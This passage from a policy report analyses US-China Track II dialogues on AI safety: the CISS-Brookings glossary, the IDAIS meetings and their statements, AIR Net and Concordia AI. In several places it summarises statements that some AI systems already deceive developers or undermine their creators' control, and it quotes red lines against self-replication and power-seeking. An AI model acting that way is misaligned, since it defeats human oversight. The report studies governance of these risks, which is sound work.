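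That phrase overstates the agreement in the published texts. Forrest also praised a "common glossary" at the webinar, but each team wrote its own. Hass and Kahl explained that the teams compared what their governments' agencies had published instead of looking for a compromise definition. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the two sides put forward 20 terms related to AI risks and each defined nine of them.

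The American and Chinese glossaries define "loss of control" differently, for example. Brookings added an entry for the term to the American glossary (Brookings, 2024) in January 2026. It covers situations in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, including because the system is misaligned or can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. Li Qiang, the team's military lawyer, wrote the Chinese entry in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li's definition applies if either the system does not operate in line with the objectives humans intended or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

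The second alternative is close to the American definition, but the first is much wider. Suppose a surveillance drone pursues the wrong target, and its operator notices and calls it back. This is a loss of control under Li's definition, because the drone did not do what people intended, but not under the American one, because a human could still direct it.

Under loss of control, Li also includes the danger that terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even though a chatbot that gives such instructions may be doing what its user wants and its developer may be able to switch it off at any time. The American entry has nothing similar, but Kahl, who is also American, discussed weapons development by non-state actors under the heading of loss of control in an essay for the dialogue.

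These distinctions would matter if the two governments agreed to notify each other of loss-of-control incidents. China might report a recalled drone or a terrorist's chatbot conversation, while the United States might see no reason to report either. Each side could then suspect the other of hiding incidents or exaggerating them.

The two entries also use different sources. The American entry is a single sentence without an official source. Li found no established Chinese definition for AI and built one from an official document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes the possibility of a self-aware AI competing with humans for control. Li then suggested borrowing two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means organizing or planning the group's actions as well as supporting it, while "effective control" requires direct orders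 for a particular act.

The gap is wider on autonomous weapons. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) repeats the Chinese government's view that an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has at least five features. It is lethal, works without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways humans cannot predict. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch fits the American definition, yet a ban on China's "unacceptable" category would not affect it.

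The partners have not resolved these differences, but resolving them was not really the aim. Dong, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said it gave the two sides something to discuss when substantive dialogue had become harder. That is useful, but it also means that progress on the glossary is weak evidence of progress on anything else.

### What each side writes, and what it leaves out

Brookings has published two collections of essays by members of both teams. In each, an American wrote the opening paper and the other authors responded, so the Chinese participants were commenting on someone else's framework.

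The first collection, on military AI, begins with Sisson's method for deciding which potential crises to address first. In response, Kahl listed practical steps the two governments could take. They could exchange their principles for testing military AI, notify each other of exercises that use it, and promise not to use it to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. They could also require human approval before their forces use any weapon in routine encounters with each other.

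Xiao's response was mostly about why such steps are difficult. Xiao described a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and gave American export controls, investment screening and restrictions on Chinese companies as examples. Kahl did not mention export controls, and Xiao did not discuss how the Chinese military uses AI.

The second collection, on misuse by terrorists and criminals, shows more agreement. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposed common safety guidelines for AI models, sharing information about attackers, and an emergency hotline. Two Chinese members, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, broadly supported these ideas. Qi added that the rules should not hold back developing countries, and Zheng wanted to extend them through the United Nations. Another American, Michael O'Hanlon, ended by urging China and Taiwan to find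 a formula for living together that both could accept, but neither Chinese essay mentioned Taiwan.

CISS framed the dialogue in its own June 2026 volume, which contains five papers by Chinese authors and no American replies. Xiao writes that China has repeatedly shown its openness to dialogue and that Washington needs "a shift in mindset". Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, recommends building on the principle of human control over nuclear weapons and warns against rushing into substantive military talks. Sun sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks, employment and global development. These priorities differ from those of Kahl, whose proposals mostly concern the two militaries.

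Qi's paper in the same volume covers military AI directly. It explains how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons before developing and fielding them, but on China it summarizes diplomatic position papers and describes no comparable rules for the armed forces. Schneider had already pointed out at the 2025 webinar that the United States had published its policies while the Americans were still waiting for similar statements from China. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, none of the Chinese panellists answered.

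Hass and another American participant, David Edelman, described the same period differently in a Brookings podcast in July 2026. They emphasized cyberattacks and biological weapons. Edelman doubted that a single UN body could keep up with the technology and noted that "intergovernmental" usually means companies and civil society are not invited. The Chinese authors see the UN as the natural place to extend any US-China agreement. The podcast did not discuss American chip controls or sanctions.

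The authors on each side tend to leave out the policies of their own government that most worry the other. One exception is Xiao (2026), who criticized Beijing in September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the new official talks, which left the United States shaping much of the discussion. The criticism was mild, but CISS published it on its own website.

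The two sides may also be getting closer on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities across many fields. In January 2025 Hass thought the Chinese experts were more sceptical about AGI than the Americans, and Lu doubted that current methods would lead to it. In the 2026 volume Lu is still unsure whether AGI will arrive, but treats it as a strategic matter for both states. Lu contrasts an American focus on the most advanced models with a Chinese focus on spreading AI through the economy. Neither paper shows that the dialogue changed anyone's mind, and the technology advanced a great deal between the two papers.

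### Did the dialogue prepare the official talks?

A few weeks before the Geneva talks of May 2024, Hass and Kahl wrote that the teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments become confident enough to deal with each other directly. China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation that promotes better relations between the two countries, went further and called Track II dialogues an "important foundation" for the official ones.

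The best evidence is the agreement on nuclear weapons. Hass and Kahl reported in spring 2024 that the two teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use them. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle that November, and Kahl later described this with pride. Forrest partly credited the glossary, which Brookings had published less than three months before the presidents met. Concordia AI credited the Geneva talks.

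The order of events fits Kahl's account, but the United States did not need persuading, because it had already committed to human control over nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The dialogue could still have helped by showing Washington that Beijing might agree, or by giving Chinese experts arguments to take to their officials. Without evidence from officials on either side, it is hard to say whether this happened.

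The Geneva meeting counts against the stronger version of the claim. In the 2026 podcast, Hass called it "shambolic" and said the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. By the time of the meeting, Brookings and CISS had held nine rounds, and Hass and Kahl had published suitable topics for the officials, including human oversight of military AI, attacks on critical infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes. But only the governments could settle the agenda, and they had not agreed on which topics to discuss.

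In the Chan collection, Zheng gives other reasons for the lack of results: different perceptions of the threat, different policies, and political change in the United States. The first two are compatible with Hass's explanation, since governments that fear different things will want to discuss different things. The American election that November cannot explain a poor meeting in May, though it may help explain why there was no second one. Both accounts are also convenient for the people giving them, because Hass runs a dialogue that offers the kind of preparation Geneva lacked, and Zheng puts part of the blame on Washington.

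The teams responded to what had gone wrong by spending a session on the official talks when they met in Bali, a month after Geneva. CISS reported afterwards that the experts wanted the governments to focus on common concerns and hold more technical exchanges. The wording is polite, but it points to the same problem Hass later described more bluntly.

Edelman made a more modest claim in the podcast that fits the evidence better. He said officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues", so outsiders can explore ideas for them, and governments can adopt or disown the results. But when Xiao wrote in early September 2026, Beijing had not set out a public agenda for the renewed official dialogue, which had yet to take place. There was little public sign that 14 rounds of Track II talks had helped the governments align their plans.

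### Tsinghua's other formats

CISS used a different format for its online meeting with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, on 3 April 2025. The meeting covered competition and cooperation in AI and the spread of AI to developing countries. According to CISS (2025), Da Wei and Rick Waters, the director of Carnegie's China center, co-chaired it. Each session had one Chinese and one American main speaker, and each side provided one moderator.

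This meeting was more open than the Brookings rounds. Within two weeks, CISS published a summary of what each main speaker said, including an American's account of the debate in Washington over AI exports. In its notices on the Brookings rounds, CISS mostly attributes opinions to unnamed "experts". An online meeting is cheaper, but it lacks the dinners and private conversations that Meserole considered essential for building trust. The Chinese speakers, Dong and Lu, also belong to the Brookings dialogue team, so the new partner added no new Chinese speakers.

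Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xiao is also a vice dean, works mainly in public. Its founding dean was the public policy scholar Xue Lan. Its main event is a large annual forum on AI cooperation and governance, where Chinese and foreign guests give speeches and sit on panels. By the National Committee's definition, the forum is a conference, not a dialogue. A foreign organization can meet many people there, but it would need a smaller, private meeting to exchange memos on how AI weapons fail.

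## What changes when a Chinese research academy hosts the scientists?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have had the same four founders since 2023 but a different local partner at each of their five meetings. Chinese institutions hosted two of the meetings, which allows a rough comparison. The meetings in China attracted more people from Chinese AI companies and gave the scientists a session with senior Chinese officials. The statements signed there don't look weaker than those signed in Europe.

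Unlike the dialogue CISS runs with Brookings, IDAIS has computer scientists as its core participants, and they publish a consensus statement after every meeting.

### Four founders and a small non-profit

Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Because two of the four founders work in China, even a meeting without a Chinese host has Chinese scientists who can invite colleagues and vouch for the organizers.

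The AI safety non-profit FAR.AI worked with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation to organize the first meeting, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which has run the series since. SAIF began as a project within FAR.AI. The two began to separate in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, and FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the separation was complete. SAIF's page *Our mission* describes it as a US non-profit with 501(c)3 status, a tax exemption for charities.

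According to FAR.AI's page about IDAIS, SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs. That rule would still allow money from BAAI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which build AI models but are not companies. The announcements of the two meetings in China don't mention what the Chinese hosts paid. The Packard Foundation, an American funder, lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

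### The hosts in Beijing and Shanghai

The Beijing city government and China's science ministry backed the founding of BAAI in 2018. The institute became known abroad for WuDao, a series of very large AI models it released in 2021. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in March 2025, a year after it hosted IDAIS.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the Beijing meeting as a partnership between BAAI and SAIF. It does not explain who chose the topics or the Chinese guests, so BAAI could have been a co-convener or only a host. The meeting took place at the Aman Summer Palace hotel, so BAAI did not simply lend its own rooms. As a foreign non-profit, FAR.AI probably needed a Chinese partner to file the event with the police.

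The Shanghai meeting had two local hosts, both with support from the city's government. One was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute whose dean, Yao, is one of the dialogue's founders. The institute's Chinese name contains Yao's given name, Qizhi.

The other host, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds AI models and has a large safety programme. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the laboratory published a framework that July for managing severe AI risks and tested 18 leading models against it. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and has an interest in its success. The framework sets warning signs and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. These clearly overlap with the subjects of IDAIS, so the laboratory could contribute research as well as local arrangements.

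### Counting the signatories

The signatory lists are the best public evidence of whom each host brought in. In the table below, "Chinese" means affiliated with an institution or company in mainland China. It includes Fu Ying, the former chair of CISS, although the lists give no affiliation for Fu. It excludes Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich, and signatories from Singapore.

| Meeting | Local partner | Chinese signatories | All signatories | Chinese share | From Chinese AI or technology companies |
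|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation | 4 | 19 | 21% | 0 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | 13 | 24 | 54% | 4 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 12 | 33 | 36% | 1 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 | 32 | 47% | 2 |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | At least 2 | – | – | – |

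The London row counts only Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, whom Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names as signatories. This count is a minimum, so it cannot show whether Chinese participation fell.

The organizers' records differ slightly for the earlier meetings. The IDAIS website listed 31 signatories for Venice, 11 of them Chinese. FAR.AI's page adds Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. Ya-Qin Zhang was a convener in Venice, so the longer list is probably right. FAR.AI's page also adds McGurk at the first two meetings. For Ditchley Park, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists the same 19 names as the IDAIS website. These differences affect the Chinese share most in Beijing, where adding McGurk would lower it from 54% to 52%.

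The organizers' staff affect the Chinese share of signatories more, because they also sign. In Venice, five of the 33 signatories worked for SAIF or FAR.AI. Excluding organizers' staff, Chinese experts were a majority of signatories at both meetings in China (59% in Beijing and 54% in Shanghai), but not at Ditchley Park (24%) or in Venice (43%).

The list of signatories is not a reliable record of who attended in person. FAR.AI's announcement names Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner from Toronto, among those who attended in Beijing in 2024. But Concordia AI thought that his 2025 trip to Shanghai was probably his first to China, which suggests that he joined the Beijing meeting online. The IDAIS website names Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee in Shanghai, but he is not on the list of signatories.

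### Who came with each host?

The first meeting had four Chinese signatories: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, BAAI's founding chairman Zhang HongJiang, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All four signed again in Beijing, along with nine newcomers.

Two of the newcomers were BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan. Four more came from companies: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI; and Tian Suning, chairman of the software company AsiaInfo. The other three were Fu Ying, the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan, and Yang Yaodong, who leads an alignment research group at Peking University.

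In Shanghai, five signatories had posts at the two host institutions. Yao, Xu Wei and He Tianxing belonged to the Qi Zhi Institute, and Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie to the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two others, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and helps set technical standards. They were the first people from CAICT to sign one of these statements. Nobody from BAAI signed the Shanghai statement.

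Wei's presence could affect what happens to the ideas afterwards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen now chairs a group working on AI safety standards and that Wei is one of its vice-chairs. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognize each other's safety evaluations. Both are also IDAIS themes, but there is no evidence that Zhou or Wei took them from the dialogue.

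The host's local network also mattered. At least eight of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai held posts at institutions or companies in the city, including two scholars from Fudan University and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. Among the Beijing signatories, only Yao listed a Shanghai post. A foreign organizer who chooses a host in one of these cities seems to also draw much of that city's AI community.

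### Did the hosts cause the difference?

The table is consistent with the idea that a Chinese host raises Chinese participation, but five meetings are too few to prove it. The host and the country also always changed together, and a researcher in Beijing can attend a meeting across town more easily than one in Italy, whoever organizes it. To separate the two effects, SAIF would have to hold a meeting abroad with BAAI as its partner, or one in China with as little help from a Chinese institution as the law allows.

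SAIF may also have chosen these hosts because their people were already taking part in the dialogues. Zhang HongJiang signed the Ditchley Park statement five months before BAAI hosted the dialogue. Three researchers from the Shanghai hosts, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, signed in Venice ten months before the Shanghai meeting.

The Shanghai meeting's effect is especially hard to judge because the meeting ended on 25 July 2025, the day before the World AI Conference opened in the same city. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the conference, and Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Xue Lan had speaking roles. Some participants and officials would have been in Shanghai that week even if the Qi Zhi Institute had not hosted the meeting.

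The Venice meeting shows that many Chinese experts will take part without a Chinese host. The local partner was the Berggruen Institute, which also helps fund the CISS-Brookings dialogue, and the meeting took place at its Venetian building, the Casa dei Tre Oci. Twelve Chinese experts signed the statement, three times as many as at Ditchley Park. Eight of them had signed in Beijing six months earlier.

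The five Beijing signatories who did not sign in Venice were BAAI's chairman and all four people from companies. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist, still represented the company, but he was also a professor at Tsinghua. The sample is small, but it suggests that Chinese academics will travel for a dialogue like this while company leaders are harder to attract. The exit controls of 2026 would strengthen that pattern. A full count for London, the first IDAIS meeting since those controls tightened, would help test this.

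The Venice meeting does not show that IDAIS could have succeeded without ever having a Chinese host. The Beijing meeting may have given Chinese scientists the confidence to go to Italy, and two of BAAI's leaders signed in Venice. The founders' relationships probably helped too. SAIF had no Chinese host in spring 2026, but it still went to China to maintain its contacts. In March, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and other experts.

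### The sessions with officials

Access to Chinese officials is the clearest difference between the meetings in China and those in Europe. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The scientists presented their proposed red lines and discussed the risk AI poses to human existence. According to the IDAIS website, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement."

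After the technical discussions in Shanghai, the scientists again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and executives. The organizers do not name the officials at either session, and no official has published an account of what happened. SAIF has an incentive to report a warm reception, and a host government can be politely enthusiastic without committing to anything.

The government side did publicize other meetings Hinton had around the World AI Conference. Concordia AI reports that Hinton, Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary. Chen is one of the 24 members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Hinton later met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Both officials spoke of pursuing development and safety together. The official summaries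 do not specify which risks they discussed, and it is unclear whether either meeting was part of the IDAIS programme.

In Venice, the scientists presented their statement to policymakers including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The organizers mention no Chinese officials. Robinson signed the statement, as did Ong Chen Hui, an official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. No signatory at the meetings in Beijing or Shanghai listed a post in a Chinese ministry.

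According to the organizers, the scientists at both meetings in China finished their discussions before they presented the result to officials. The drafting therefore looks like Track II, with a separate session for officials afterwards. The officials had no visible chance to edit the text, though the hosts could have consulted them beforehand.

It is much harder to tell whether the sessions changed policy. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, Ya-Qin Zhang said many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. Zhang is a founder of the series, so he may know of private discussions, but he also has an interest in its reputation. The announcement does not name a policy that drew on a statement.

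### Are the statements from China weaker?

The five statements deal with different parts of the problem:

- Ditchley Park, 2023: The signatories warned that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose unacceptable risks to humanity and called for coordinated action on safety research and governance. They made technical and policy recommendations to governments and AI developers.
- Beijing, 2024: The statement called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. It also proposed measures to ensure that nobody crosses these red lines.
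- Venice, 2024: IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed international agreements to prepare for AI emergencies, and more research on how to verify safety claims. Developers of the most capable models would have to present strong evidence of safety before release and submit to independent audits.
- Shanghai, 2025: The signatories stated that some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body would help verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.
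- London, 2026: The statement warned that non-state actors with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse was not far behind. It called for a legal agreement on when dangerous capabilities should trigger testing before release and a delay, and gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

The Beijing statement contains the broadest bans of the five. Its signatories included people from Chinese companies building advanced models, so some of those calling for the bans worked at companies the bans would apply to. The Shanghai statement makes the strongest claim about loss of control. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed it, pointed out that earlier statements had mostly treated such risks as future problems.

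The statements from Europe are more detailed about enforcement. The Venice text describes how national safety authorities would register models, report incidents and prepare contingency plans. But FAR.AI says the Venice meeting was meant to find ways to enforce the red lines from Beijing, so the difference in detail may reflect the order of the work more than the country where the scientists met.

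One change between the two Chinese-hosted meetings looks like a retreat. The Beijing red lines cover the development of systems that *can* do certain things, while the Shanghai ones cover actions that AI must never take. If a company builds a model that can copy itself to other computers but has never done so, the company has crossed the Beijing line but perhaps not the Shanghai one. But outsiders may find it easier to verify what a system has done than what it might be able to do, and the Shanghai statement emphasizes verification. Since both meetings had Chinese hosts, having a Chinese host cannot by itself explain the change.

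In 2023, the Chinese founders' remarks were softer than those of their Western counterparts. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release by Russell's centre, CHAI, Ya-Qin Zhang asked governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao called on everyone to work together as a global community. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that a system was safe before training or deploying it, and Russell thought they should not be allowed to build it unless they did. Five months later in Beijing, all four signed a list of prohibitions, a firmer text than the Chinese founders' remarks might have suggested.

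The organizers have released no drafts, so a Chinese host could have removed a sentence without anyone outside noticing. One obvious omission from the published statements is how governments' own armed forces should use AI, a main subject of the CISS-Brookings dialogue. The omission also occurs outside China. The London statement is entirely about attacks that use AI, but it covers only non-state actors.

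### Two versions of the Shanghai meeting

English and Chinese accounts of the Shanghai meeting differ on who was in charge. According to the IDAIS website, SAIF hosted it "in partnership with" the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (Gu, 2025), a report on the Chinese state media site Huanqiu, lists all three as organizers, with the Qi Zhi Institute first and SAIF second. A Chinese reader would think a Shanghai institute had organized the meeting with foreign help, while an English reader would think a foreign group had organized it with help from Shanghai.

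The statement also goes by different names. IDAIS calls it a consensus statement, but Gu's report calls it the "Shanghai Consensus" and the 2024 text the "Beijing Consensus". Concordia AI also uses "Shanghai Consensus" in English. These names give the host city some of the credit for an international text, but they may just be convenient labels, since Tsinghua also uses a foreign city's name when it writes of the "London Declaration".

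For the first four meetings, the IDAIS website displays a short extract from each statement in English and Chinese. The two versions match for the first three meetings but not for the fourth, in Shanghai. The English extract is the warning that some AI systems already undermine their creators' control, while the Chinese one is a general call to ensure alignment and human control of advanced AI for the good of humanity. Gu's article also leads with the general call, but later mentions evidence that AI systems have deceived their developers. It does not mention the session with officials.

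Even an official translation can change a statement's meaning. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from the institute Ya-Qin Zhang founded, prints the London statement in English and Chinese. The English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese text puts the figures at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Because the Chinese text lowers the dollar figure but raises the number of lives, this looks like careless translation rather than an attempt to soften the message.

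The two versions also define "non-state actors" differently. The English version includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend and are able to misuse AI. The Chinese version defines them as actors who operate without a government's authorization. A criminal gang that a government secretly hires to attack a foreign power grid would fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. If governments based an agreement on the statement, they would have to decide whether such gangs count. It therefore matters who approves each language version as well as who approves the statement.

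### Zeng Yi's institute and its network with Cambridge

Another possible partner in Beijing is the institute for AI safety and governance that Zeng Yi leads. A declaration by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, calls Zeng the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, but the institute also uses the name Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance. Zeng signed the first three IDAIS statements but not the one from Shanghai.

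The institute studies long-term AI risks and wants to connect technical research with industry self-regulation and government oversight. It also aims to contribute to China's national strategies and to "amplify China's voice" in AI governance. A foreign partner should expect it to pursue both its scientific and its national aims.

In 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) as co-chairs. It belongs to the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences initiated to promote scientific cooperation among countries in the Belt and Road region. The network plans to meet regularly on selected topics and produce joint research and reports. This could sustain cooperation for longer than a three-day dialogue does, but the network's founding document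 is not evidence that it has.

AIR Net's membership is more Chinese than that of any IDAIS meeting. Of its 30 expert members, 20 have posts in mainland China, two in Hong Kong and eight elsewhere. The eight include people from universities in Germany, Brazil and Russia and researchers originally from Kenya and Brazil, but no one from an American university. At least seven of the network's leaders, experts and advisers have also signed an IDAIS statement, including both co-chairs, Xue Lan and Wei Kai of CAICT.

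AIR Net's first joint statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), demands far less than the IDAIS texts. It asks researchers to warn of risks, advise policymakers, help the public understand AI, and take a neutral, long-term view. It sets no red lines and does not ask companies to prove that their models are safe, though a statement about researchers' duties would not necessarily do either. Still, the two groups have overlapping members and produced very different texts, so an organizer cannot infer from a guest list alone how strong a statement will be.

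The roles in AIR Net are also the reverse of those in IDAIS. SAIF, an American non-profit, runs IDAIS and finds a Chinese partner for meetings in China. AIR Net's parent organization is of Chinese origin, and its foreign co-chair, Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a researcher at a British university. He may have a real say over AIR Net's research agenda, but the founding statement does not set out how the co-chairs divide their powers or what happens if they disagree.

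## What part does Concordia AI play?

Concordia AI mostly runs public forums and explains Chinese AI safety work to foreigners in English. It has also co-hosted at least two closed workshops with foreign partners, in Singapore in December 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. It can tell an organizer which Chinese scientists work on a problem, but it has usually relied on a larger institution to provide the occasion for its events in mainland China.

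### The organization and its income

Concordia AI calls itself a certified social enterprise, which does not settle its legal form. *Brian Tse*, the Bush China Foundation's short biography of Concordia AI's founder, calls it a startup. That is weak evidence that Concordia AI is a company, and a company cannot file a foreign group's meeting with the police.

Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a page on a Singapore government website. GovAI's *Brian Tse* mentions offices in Beijing and Singapore and lists Tse's posts in China and abroad. In China, Tse advises the World AI Conference, sits on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, and contributes AI expertise to a think tank under the country's main association of scientists and engineers. Abroad, Tse is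 a policy affiliate of GovAI and helps steer the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a meeting of researchers first held in May 2025, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026). These posts make Tse a useful contact for foreign organizers, but not a neutral judge of the institutions involved.

Kwan Yee Ng manages Concordia AI's work on Track II dialogues. Ng previously worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a well-known scholar of US-China relations, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (*Kwan Yee Ng*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by experts from many countries, lists Ng as a contributor. Other staff specialize in technical research or governance. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write much of the English newsletter.

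Concordia AI's fullest statement about its finances is a slide on conflicts of interest in *The State of AI Safety in China*. The slide says the organization is independent and that no government or political group funds it. It also discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says none of the consulting was related to the report.

The slide does not list the companies, the amounts or the share of income that came from fees, and it does not mention grants. This matters because Concordia AI also tests the safety of leading models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, and readers cannot check whether the developers of those models are also clients. The slide dates from May 2024, so the sources of income may have changed since.

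### Public forums and closed workshops

Concordia AI's best-documented events are these:

| Date | Event | Concordia AI's role | Partner or larger event |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Forum on AI safety and alignment | Co-host | BAAI conference |
| 9 December 2023 | Session on frontier AI in Hong Kong | Moderator and chair | Governance forum run by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
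| 5 July 2024 | Forum in Shanghai | Host | World AI Conference |
| 3 December 2024 | Closed workshop in Singapore | Co-host | AI Verify Foundation |
| July 2025 | Forum in Shanghai | Host | World AI Conference |
| July 2025 | Closed workshop in Shanghai | Co-host | Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres |
| July 2026 | Forum in Shanghai | Host | World AI Conference |

The Singapore workshop was about testing AI systems for safety. More than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries attended, according to Concordia AI (2024). They heard how different jurisdictions test models and then discussed in small groups how to identify, measure, reduce and monitor risks.

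Concordia AI was probably a co-convener of this dialogue, since there were only two hosts, but the published summary doesn't explain how they chose the guests. The summary doesn't attribute views to anyone, and participants did not have to endorse it. It says formal testing standards might be premature and suggests that countries jointly develop open sets of tests. It also warns that harshly punishing companies that report incidents would discourage reporting.

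The Shanghai workshop covered early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI names five co-hosts: the Carnegie Endowment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab, CISS and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organizations on several continents. With six hosts, Concordia AI's influence over the event is hard to judge. If the event needed a filing, Tsinghua was an obvious candidate to make it.

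Both workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Neither appears to have been part of a series like the one CISS runs with Brookings, so they would count as conferences by the standards of the National Committee's survey.

A workshop on research priorities, announced as *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, is harder to classify. Concordia AI organized it with the Singapore AI Safety Hub and Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which runs IDAIS. The hosts approved each registration, and 38 people had signed up. But anyone could apply through a public page, so it was not closed in the same sense as the other two events.

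Concordia AI takes part in other organizers' meetings as a guest. Tse signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai and attended the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organizations invited to the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### The Shanghai forum of July 2024

Concordia AI (2024) published a detailed account of its 2024 forum. The programme covered safety research, safety testing, guidance for policymakers and international governance. Leaving out Concordia AI's five moderators, 26 people spoke:

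| Employer's location | Speakers | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| China | 15 | Shanghai AI Laboratory (4), Tsinghua (2), Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2), and one each from seven others, including CAICT and the Shanghai city government |
| United States | 6 | Carnegie (2), University of California, Berkeley (2), Frontier Model Forum, Hugging Face |
| Canada | 2 | Université de Montréal, Centre for International Governance Innovation |
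| Britain, France and Singapore | 3 | Oxford, the research institute Inria, Singapore's government |

At least seven of the speakers have signed an IDAIS statement, including Yoshua Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan. None worked for a Chinese AI company. The forum was therefore a good place to meet Chinese academics and people from state-backed laboratories, but less useful for meeting engineers at firms such as Zhipu AI or ByteDance.

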